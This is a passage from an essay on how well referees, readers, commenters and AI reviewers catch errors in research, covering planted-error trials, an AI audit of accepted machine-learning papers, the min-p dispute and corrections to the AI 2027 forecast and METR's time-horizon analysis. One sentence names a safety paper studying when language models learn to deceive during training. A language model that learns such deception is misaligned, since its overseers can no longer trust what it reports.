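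Richard Smith, then editor of the BMJ, replied that Greenhalgh was wrong, "as far as I can remember", and that the journal had run similar studies more than once. He also denied that the journal treated reviewing as mere error-spotting, noting that some of the inserted errors concerned interpretation. Neither letter included data on how many reviewers had stopped early.

The 607-reviewer trial provides some evidence on whether reviewers stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues accept that some may have done so, but this can explain short lists of errors only from reviewers who recommended rejection. Those who did not recommend it found fewer errors than those who did, and under 40% of them reported the biased randomisation. On the second paper, 24% of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection, although the paper was poor enough to deserve it.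 These reviewers may have put little effort into an unpaid exercise, but finding a fatal flaw was not why they stopped.

The objection is stronger for reviewers who recommended rejection, because their reports show only the minimum they noticed. A catch rate of about 30% therefore probably underestimates what referees could find if an editor asked for a complete list, though nobody knows by how much. It is still a fair measure of what they reported. Unlisted errors may do little harm if a journal rejects the paper and the authors abandon it, but a forum post stays online even if a commenter thinks it is hopeless, and the author can correct only the errors the commenter mentions.

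The trial might also have overstated or understated normal performance because reviewers knew they were in a study. Some searched the literature, recognised the originals and assumed the papers were good. Others realised that somebody had corrupted the papers and looked harder for errors.

### Readers searching a published paper

Most people who read a forum post have not agreed to review it and may have no expertise in its methods. The closest experiment to an open comment thread used ordinary readers and a paper whose errors nobody had planted. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues recruited 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors. They asked these readers to look for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true, in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell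 treatment for heart failure.

The researchers, some of whom had already criticised the paper in print, knew of 37 discrepancies in it before they started, and the readers found two more. One table showed patients' oxygen uptake falling from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres, a change of −7, but gave the change as −29.3. Patients who had died or lost contact with the study apparently returned for later tests.

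Each of the 260 readers could have found 39 discrepancies, for a total of 10,140 possible detections. Readers made 474 of these detections, or 4.7%. Sixty-two percent of readers found none, and the most successful found 26. The scoring was generous, because a reader who pointed out one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every example of that type in the table. Readers with published research who spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

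Eighty-two percent of readers missed even the easiest discrepancy, a significant difference between the treated and untreated patients at the start of the study. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a 1-to-4 scale of heart-failure severity.

These results suggest how many readers a comment thread might need. If each reader independently has an 18% chance of noticing an error, 12 readers give a 90% chance that at least one of them will. If the chance is 4.7%, it takes 48 readers. Finding an error that all 260 readers missed may take hundreds or thousands of readers, as Cole and colleagues point out. They argue that journals should let readers share what they find, since each person sees so little. That is a good argument for public comments, but it depends on many people searching the same paper, and most of the biomedical preprints that Carneiro and colleagues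 studied received no comments.

Forum commenters could do better or worse than these readers. Half of the participants were medical students, and the median reader who reported a time spent 20 minutes on the task, whereas people who comment on a technical post have usually chosen it because they know or care about the subject. But nobody tells commenters to look for errors. Even with that instruction, only 30% of Cole's participants later described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Many instead compared the treatment groups or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do when they read a paper.

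### AI reviewers and planted errors

Experiments on AI reviewers use far more altered papers, but their catch rates depend heavily on how the experimenters choose the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, set out to plant errors that would undermine a paper's main claims. They started with 623 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, then proceeded as follows:

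1. A language model lists the paper's main claims.
2. The model rewrites one or more passages so that a conceptual error undermines one of those claims.
3. A fresh copy of the same model searches the altered paper, and the researchers discard any error it finds.
4. Each model under test reads the finished paper and returns up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first.

This left 713 altered papers with one planted error in each. GPT 5 did best. Its ten passages included the error in 39.1% of papers, and its top three did in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, finding the error in 19.8% of papers with ten passages. The third step makes the test much harder, especially for these two models, because they planted the errors and had already failed to find the ones they planted. Newer models have since replaced all five that the team tested, so the figures are weak evidence about current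 systems.

The team also had people check 118 of the planted errors, and 110 were valid. The other eight restated an assumption, described a simplification differently or drew attention to an existing limitation. Researchers who try to plant an error therefore sometimes produce a disagreement of judgement instead.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general-purpose models and two commercial review services. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. The models had found almost all of an easier first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting important text. Seven of these deletions were missed by every system. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a careful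 reader should ask whether the authors had reported only flattering results, but no system raised the question. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, and a language model decided which of the systems' comments matched them.

Zubeldia and colleagues report the most detailed results by type of error. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, then tested twelve AI reviewers. These included their own system, Skepthical, which reads cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. The table gives catch rates for six of the systems. The first five had detailed instructions on what to check, and Claude Code is a coding agent that could also run programs.

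| AI reviewer | Citations, ML | Numbers, ML | Mathematics, ML | General issues, ML | All errors, ML | All errors, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 58% | 62% | 58% | 51% | 37% |
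| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, yet it caught almost nothing even in its own field.

Citation errors were the hardest type for most of the capable systems to catch. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of them, and none of the other eleven reviewers caught more than 27%. Skepthical had to download the cited papers, which Claude Code could have done but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models already knew much of that literature. They may know less about the forum posts and technical reports that AI safety research also cites.

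The reviewer's instructions also affected how many errors it caught. When the researchers gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 34% of the errors in machine-learning papers, compared with 73% when it had detailed instructions. With a shorter prompt that named four kinds of error to look for, it caught 67%. A general request for a review may therefore be a poor test of how many errors an AI reviewer can find. The same could be true of commissioned human reviewers, but these experiments did not test that.

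The overall rates also include trivial errors. Among general issues in the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers together caught 71% of the "subtle" errors, such as typos and repeated words. They caught only 45% of the "clear" errors, which included results that contradict the stated method and references to evidence missing from the paper. The clear errors are much more likely to affect a paper's conclusions.

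Zubeldia and colleagues also looked for something like the early stopping that Greenhalgh described. Each altered copy contained four errors, and a blatant one might have distracted the reviewer from the others. Reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. These differences could easily be due to chance. The test could not show whether reviewers would have caught more errors in copies that contained only one.

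None of these three projects gave the altered papers to human referees. The BMJ reviewers' 30% and GPT-5.5's 81% come from different papers with different errors, so the gap does not measure how much better the AI is.

### Pooling reviewers and counting false alarms

Litvak's eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one, GPT-5.5, caught alone. Pooling helps when reviewers miss different errors. The systems would have caught only 71 together if the others had found nothing that GPT-5.5 missed, and nearly all 100 if each system's misses had been independent of the others'. The actual total was in between because some errors were hard for every system.

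The same reasoning applies to human referees. Suppose each has a 30% chance of finding any given error. Three referees working separately would together find 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the errors. But suppose a third of the errors are easy, and each referee has a 70% chance of finding any one of them, while the rest are hard, and the chance is 10%. One referee would still find 30% on average, but three would find only about 50%, because they would mostly find the same easy errors.

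Adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than repeating the same one. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. The commercial service Refine.ink caught fewer errors than several general-purpose models, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did. Among the astrophysics errors studied by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical ones and Claude Code caught 91%. The errors they caught overlapped hardly more than chance would predict, so together the two would miss only about 2% of the numerical errors.

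Pooling also combines the reviewers' false alarms, which Litvak could not count. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and together found an average of 9.3 planted errors per paper. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on its best run and caught 71 errors. Its precision was between about 14%, if every unmatched comment was a false alarm, and 100%, if every one identified a real flaw in the original paper. With its reasoning setting turned off, the same model made 704 comments and caught 66 errors. Ranking by catch rate alone would treat these two runs as nearly equal, even though the second gave the authors 192 more comments to read.

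Zubeldia and colleagues did estimate false alarms, using unaltered copies of their papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false, although GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions reached 13% on machine-learning papers. The leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Researchers who write theoretical safety papers might therefore spend many hours checking objections to correct proofs.

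The real false-alarm rates may be higher. A language model set aside complaints that were tentative or open to interpretation before judging the rest, and the researchers did not count ambiguous complaints as false. The AI judges often disagreed about general complaints, and nobody checked their verdicts on false alarms by hand. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints, which could have favoured Skepthical. The catch rates are somewhat better supported, because a human checked 132 decisions about whether a reviewer had found a planted error in one paper and agreed with the AI judges on 127. In the other five, the judges had credited the reviewer with finding the error and the human disagreed.

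### What carries over to AI safety research

Experimenters have to score what reviewers catch, so they plant errors that they can define and check. Many are local, such as a changed sign, a wrong total or a misquoted source. AI safety papers contain errors like these too, and there is no obvious reason for a safety researcher to notice a wrong percentage much more reliably than a medical referee would. The BMJ trial and Cole's study therefore give good reason to doubt that one careful reader will find most of the errors in a safety paper. They are much weaker evidence for any particular catch rate, because the readers, subjects and methods differ.

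Experimenters can also plant unsupported inferences if the gap between evidence and conclusion is plain. Baxt and colleagues did this with a whole manuscript, and Zubeldia and colleagues added sweeping generalisations to some papers' conclusions. Disputes about framing are harder to include. In the earlier example, a reviewer doubted that 60 staged attempts at sabotage reveal much about a real saboteur. An experimenter could not put that objection in an answer key, because the authors could reject it without making a mistake.

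Some real errors in conceptual arguments are hard to plant. An essay might use "goal" to mean a system's training objective in one section and its actual motivation in another, then draw a conclusion that holds only if the two are the same. The argument is flawed even though no single sentence is wrong. FLAWS comes closest to testing for such errors because its planted errors can span several passages, but its papers are from a machine-learning conference, and its scoring requires a reviewer to identify a particular passage.

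The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. In the machine-learning test, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81% of errors when the four types were equally common. If 70% of the errors in real safety papers were misdescribed sources and the other three types made up 10% each, the same reviewer would catch only about 67%. Nobody knows the real mix in safety papers, and Litvak acknowledges that it is unknown in psychology too. Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones, because the authors have already checked their papers and missed them.

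None of these experiments tested forum commenters, and none used a set of papers chosen from AI safety. Some of the ICML papers in FLAWS may concern safety, but its results cover the whole collection. Planting errors in a live forum post would mislead people who rely on it, so researchers would need volunteers who know that the posts may contain deliberate mistakes. Those volunteers might search harder than usual, as some BMJ reviewers did when they realised that the papers they were reviewing had been altered.

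## Errors left in papers that passed refereeing

Planting errors in papers tests how well reviewers search those papers. Comparing informal review with refereeing also requires an estimate of how many natural errors remain in papers that referees have accepted. In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues tried to count these errors by running an AI checker over 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues.

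### An AI check of 2,500 accepted papers

The team drew 1,600 papers at random from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal. The oldest were from 2018. The checker worked in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Its instructions tell it to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments.
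2. GPT-5 then rechecks each item on the list, discards false alarms and marks the mistakes that may be substantive.
3. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by where they appear in the paper.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction, or reports that it has no immediate fix.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 2,481 of the 2,500 papers had at least one flagged mistake. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics. The last column of the table shows how many planted mistakes of each type the checker caught in a separate test.

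| Type of mistake | Share of flagged mistakes | Catch rate on planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% |

Most of the mistakes were minor. One robotics paper, for example, gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in about 27% of the papers. The share was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR. Because the team's definition of "substantive" includes mistakes that only confuse readers, the share of papers whose main conclusion is wrong is probably much lower.

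Some papers that passed refereeing had serious errors. A proof in an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control divides the probability density of one policy by that of another, but the first policy always picks a single action, so it has no density. This mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results. A theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper states conditions under which a network never gives two different graphs the same representation. The person checking the flagged mistake disproved the theorem with a pair of two-node graphs.

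To estimate precision, the team sampled 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag and divided them among themselves to check. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from the software that converts PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root from a correct formula. To estimate the catch rate, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. It caught 60% of the planted mistakes on average.

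If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper are real, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If those are 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper has roughly 6.5. The 83.2% could be wrong for the full sample because the team judged its own tool, and only on papers with a potentially substantive flag. The 60% could also be wrong, since natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

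The number of flagged mistakes per paper also rose over time, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. Longer files could explain part of the increase at NeurIPS, which began requiring authors to include appendices in the main PDF only in 2024. But the number still rose when the team checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. That test accounts for length, but not for authors fitting more formulas into those pages.

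### Errors outside the audit's reach

The audit counts the errors that remained after refereeing, which is not enough to calculate the referees' catch rate. Suppose two conferences publish papers with six errors each. If the papers had twelve errors each when submitted to one conference and six when submitted to the other, the referees' catch rates were 50% and zero, but an audit of the published papers would give the same result for both.

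Referees also keep errors out of a conference by rejecting papers, and an audit of accepted papers misses those errors. If rejected papers have many more errors, refereeing protects a conference's readers better than the audit suggests. The omission also makes the trend hard to interpret, because referees may have become less careful, or they may be catching the same share of a growing number of errors. Running the checker on rejected papers, and on both the submitted and final versions of accepted papers, would help separate these explanations.

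The checker also read only the papers, so it could not detect mistakes in code or data unless they left a trace in the text. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes such a mistake in Sabre, a method for protecting image classifiers and similar systems from inputs designed to fool them. A leading security conference accepted the Sabre paper in 2024, but the published evaluation code contained a bug. Correcting one line raised the success rate of attacks to 100%. The Sabre paper contained warning signs, such as the claim that Sabre was more accurate under attack than when nobody was attacking it, but finding the bug required reading the code.

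In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 empirical papers and used an AI agent to compare each paper's claims with its code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, a median of seven per paper. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the method in the code. Missing code prevents anyone from checking the results, but it is not in itself an error, because the results may still be right.

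In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an attempt to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks that year. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Another Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* by 程 (2026), gives the same counts, but out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Either way, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one in ten papers.

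Many of these failures do not prove that a result was wrong. Some papers lacked necessary files or depended on outdated software, and four used models that are no longer available. But 程 also describes a clear contradiction in one paper, which promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%. Finding such errors is expensive. 机器之心 puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900 per paper, compared with less than 50 cents for the text checker of Bianchi and colleagues.

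### The missing audit of safety papers and forum posts

None of these audits reports results for AI safety papers as a group. Some safety papers were within the scope of a larger project in 2026, in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. The project aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents. In 19 days, 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, but teams working separately reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later disproved some of the falsifications.

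Not every paper on the list got a real test. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a safety paper, studies when language models learn to deceive during training. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, instead gave an existing commercial model five mathematics problems, and it solved two. That result is no evidence for or against the paper's claims about deception.

Nobody appears to have run the same checker on refereed papers and unrefereed forum posts, so there is no Alignment Forum figure to compare with the rough estimate of 6.5 errors per accepted paper. Checking 500 posts at 50 cents each would cost $250, though having experts verify the reports would cost much more. The bigger obstacle is making the counts comparable. Over half of the mistakes in the audit were mathematical, so an essay without equations would probably get fewer flags even if nobody had reviewed it. A fair comparison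 would need posts and papers of similar length and content, and separate estimates of the checker's precision and catch rate on each.

### Errors in a top-rated ICLR paper

One ICLR 2025 paper shows in more detail what referees can miss. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p, a rule that excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 60%, min-p excludes every token below 6%. The researchers claimed that this produced better and more varied text than existing rules. The paper had the 18th-highest review score at the conference, which selected it for a talk, an honour for about the top 1% of submissions.

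*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p and found several errors. The original paper reported that min-p was used in over 54,000 repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with a combined 1.1 million stars (user endorsements). These figures came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which returns many unrelated results. By comparison, eight leading language-model repositories had only 453,000 stars combined. Apparently nobody had checked the original figures, and three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the reviews, had praised min-p's popularity.

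The human evaluation also had problems. Participants rated text from three rules, but the paper left out the scores for one of them, a third of the data. Its authors then combined all the settings in a single statistical test and concluded that min-p was better "across all settings". Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, reports separate tests of 12 comparisons. Min-p did significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the extra chance of false positives when running 12 tests.

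After the critics contacted them, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and removed the adoption figures, so these were errors even by their own standard. They did not withdraw the main claim, and part of the remaining dispute is a matter of judgement. In their results on school mathematics problems, min-p scores 18.4% at a high temperature, a setting that makes text more varied, while its main rival, top-p, scores 0.7%. At a lower temperature, top-p is slightly ahead, by 36.1% to 35.2%. The critics accept that min-p may help at high temperatures, but say the advantage has little practical value because every rule performs worse there. They also found that the rules performed about equally when each got the same amount of tuning. Schaeffer (2025) notes an exception in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post with the same title as the critique. Min-p scored higher on two models when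 the critics reran the test with a different prompt format.

An AI checker that read only the paper would probably have missed the most embarrassing of these errors. The omitted scores were in a separate data file, and disproving the adoption figures required searching GitHub. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues used had no search tool.

### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer says that when the critics contacted ICLR's programme chairs, the chairs told them to post a comment on OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers and reviews. Conferences then rejected the critique more than once, and a reviewer at ICML 2026 referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct". This is one side's account, and the critique may have had other weaknesses. An award-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper later used min-p as its example of a rule that makes text more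 diverse. The outputs remained very similar, and the paper concluded that researchers needed to change how they train models. If min-p does not increase diversity, the experiment cannot support that conclusion.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the problem is general. The largest machine-learning conferences usually have no editorial board that can remove a paper after acceptance, no way to attach a correction and no power to make authors withdraw. One of their examples directly affects alignment research. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the best. An influential OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this shifts the outputs from the original model's, and other researchers used it to study what happens when a model is optimised too hard for a high score. The formula turned out to be only an upper limit, and Schaeffer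 and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked the earlier results. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, so it shows that corrections can fail but not how often.

As a remedy, they proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track in a paper published in NeurIPS's own track for position papers. Referees would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and important, and the criticised authors would take part in the review. The conference would link accepted critiques to the original papers. The min-p critique was their sample submission.

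Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections to a special track for critiques. The first is that main conference tracks already accept some critiques, one of which won an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to work that only corrects somebody else's. The second is that the track might attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict criteria would keep out. The third is that refutations can be wrong. The critics of a defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The conflicting results in the Hugging Face project make this the most serious objection, and answering it would require referees to check the critic's code as well as the text. The proposed criteria would also favour critiques of influential papers, leaving errors in obscure ones without a route to correction.

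No major conference is known to have adopted the track under that name. NeurIPS came closest by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a programme for studies that retest published results, an official track for its December 2026 meeting. In its *MLRC 2026* announcement, NeurIPS welcomes failed reproductions as much as successful ones. But under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a study first, and the papers do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* also allow it to reject a study that reruns an experiment without drawing a broader lesson. The new track therefore suits full replication studies better than a short report that one lemma in an accepted paper is false. Someone who found only such an error would still have to write to the authors or post a public comment.

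## Errors that comments and public critiques caught and missed

Readers who find a mistake in AI safety research often have no editor to write to, so they report it in a comment thread, a blog post or a private message. Several of these reports have led authors to correct a proof, a graph or an argument. But a mistake in one of the field's most discussed measurements lasted nearly a year. All of these cases are known only because someone eventually found the error, so they are better evidence of how corrections happen than of how often they happen.

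### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of its five research supplements forecasts the arrival of "superhuman coders", AI systems that do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast as a person and at a thirtieth of the cost. The project said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it. It is unclear how many of them read this supplement or ran its code. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

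In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the supplement almost as long as the supplement. The physicist had worked through the roughly 300 lines of simulation code in their spare time and used it to redraw the forecast's curves. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before publication.

The supplement relies on data from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes with a given probability, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They gave a probability of roughly 40% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and about the same to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first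 doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. titotal described a test in which a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for superhuman coders, although the median moved to 2035.

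Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, replied publicly and accepted three mistakes:

- A graph they had posted on social media did not closely match a typical run of the model.
- One argument for the faster curve pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, about one month later for a recent model compared with a rumoured seven for GPT-4. But a shrinking delay brings release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it was.
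- Their predicted dates for AI systems to reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven eight-hour research tasks, did not fit their own time-horizon forecast. They agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the model.

They also promised to clarify that growth in the "exponential" scenario was faster than exponential once the model included AI's help with research, and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench forecasts by judgement after fitting a curve. They awarded titotal $500 under the project's bounty programme.

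They did not accept that the model was too weak to publish. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and they defended modelling influences on which there is little data. They agreed that their choice of faster curve was "fairly arbitrary", but found titotal's alternative less plausible. Most of these are disagreements of judgement that later data have not settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

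It is unclear how much the critique changed the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median date, then added a note that the resulting changes plausibly could. Lifland had put a revised model online on 8 June, before the critique appeared. The revised model addressed some of titotal's objections, for example by treating the 10% figure as uncertain. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, with a probability of about 25–40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

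In December 2025 the project released a new model, which predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the April version had. The main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. titotal had criticised the earlier treatment of this speed-up, but the forecasters had not examined that part of the critique closely when they replied, so it is unclear whether the critique prompted the change. The new model is also sensitive to its assumptions. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note that changing one parameter, which controls how much easier each doubling becomes, can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

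### Would a journal have caught the problems?

The economist Tyler Cowen praised titotal's critique and argued that the project should have submitted its work to a journal. A forum commenter agreed, arguing that an independent editor would have asked somebody to read the model closely before the public saw it. The authors would have had to satisfy that editor, whereas they could choose which of titotal's points to act on. The commenter added that most readers cannot check a simulation themselves, that many who saw the forecast will never see the critique, and that titotal could still have criticised the published version after refereeing.

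The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected Cowen's argument, partly because he thought AI research moves too fast to wait for journals. The commenter granted that refereeing can be frustratingly slow. Delay matters more than usual for a two-year forecast, because a long review could take up much of the period the forecast covers.

A referee could have caught the backwards argument about release dates just by reading carefully. Finding the mismatch between the RE-Bench dates and the time-horizon forecast took more work, because titotal had to compare two parts of the model. The misleading graph was on social media and might never have been in a submission. NeurIPS does not require its referees to open supplementary code, and few referees would write a report as long as the paper. Journal review would therefore probably have caught some of these mistakes, but there is little reason to expect that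 it would have caught them all. Referees did review METR's own time-horizon paper, and they missed a mistake in its analysis.

### The regularisation mistake in METR's time horizons

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thank 22 people, including Lifland, for feedback on drafts. NeurIPS then accepted the paper for its 2025 main track.

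To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to each AI model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR should have chosen the h and β that best fitted the results. Instead, its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². This technique, called regularisation, can stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve too shallow.

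Suppose an AI model solves 70% of four-hour tasks. These figures are invented, but they show how the slope affects both horizons:

| Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 0.8, too shallow | 11.5 hours | 2.0 hours |

The shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so it overstates how long a task the model can complete half the time. Correcting the slope lowers this 50% horizon by 19%. The penalty raised the horizon for the strongest models because METR had few tasks long enough to show where their success rate fell to 50%. For weak models, it tended to lower the horizon.

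METR made the correction on 3 March 2026, almost a year after the paper appeared, according to the update log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Alexander Barry wrote in a later METR note that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR does not identify who found the mistake in either the log or the note, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions only "a modelling error correction". The catch therefore cannot be credited to public comments or to METR's own staff.

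Neither the 22 draft readers nor the NeurIPS referees got the mistake fixed. They either overlooked the regularisation penalty on the slope or failed to persuade METR to remove it. METR had published its analysis code, and outsiders were reanalysing its data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, one of the most detailed public attacks on the work, does not mention regularisation. It concentrates on how METR chose its tasks and timed people. Those choices may matter more than the slope penalty, but examining them would not lead a critic to it.

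Kwa and colleagues also gave readers a reason not to check the regularisation by reporting that their trend was not sensitive to it. They had tried strengths between 0.01 and 0.2, but not zero, and their claim was about the trend across many models, not the horizon of any one model. The claim was reasonable for the trend, because a 20% cut in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the paper's rate. The correction changed the headline figures for the newest models but not the main conclusion of rapid exponential growth.

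### What METR accepted from its critics

Critics had raised other problems with the time-horizon work. Witkin argued that METR's tasks were unrealistic, that solutions to some of them were probably in models' training data, and that the human times came from a small group of people recruited mainly through METR's professional network. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, though it offered bonuses for speed. *How to game the METR plot* objected that progress in 2025 fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks.

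METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. But one of the paper's main authors addressed criticism of the work in the January 2026 note, and Barry tested several possible weaknesses in March.

| Criticism | METR's position |
|---|---|
| The tasks are tidier than real work | Accepted, and already stated in the paper, which found a similar trend on messier tasks |
| People who knew the work would be faster | Accepted. On a few internal tasks, METR's own staff were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors |
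| The error bars leave out uncertainty in the human times | Accepted. A rough correction might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March, by 25–40% |
| Models may have seen public tasks in training | Tested. Removing those tasks usually changed 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7 |
| There are too few long tasks | Accepted as a growing problem, even after METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to about 230 |
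| The results support no meaningful conclusion | Rejected. The author still defends the long-run growth rate |

The fall for Opus 4.6 does not show that the model had memorised solutions. Almost all of the fall came from its high scores on RE-Bench, and Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Barry thought the more likely explanation was that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon.

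Witkin was right that the error bars ignored uncertainty in the human times, but went too far in concluding that this uncertainty would hide any signal. In a separate analysis, Kwa and colleagues had multiplied every task length by random errors to see how much their forecast changed. The January note adds that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even large timing errors should have little effect on the doubling time. It concedes a narrower problem, which METR's Tom Cunningham had raised internally. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

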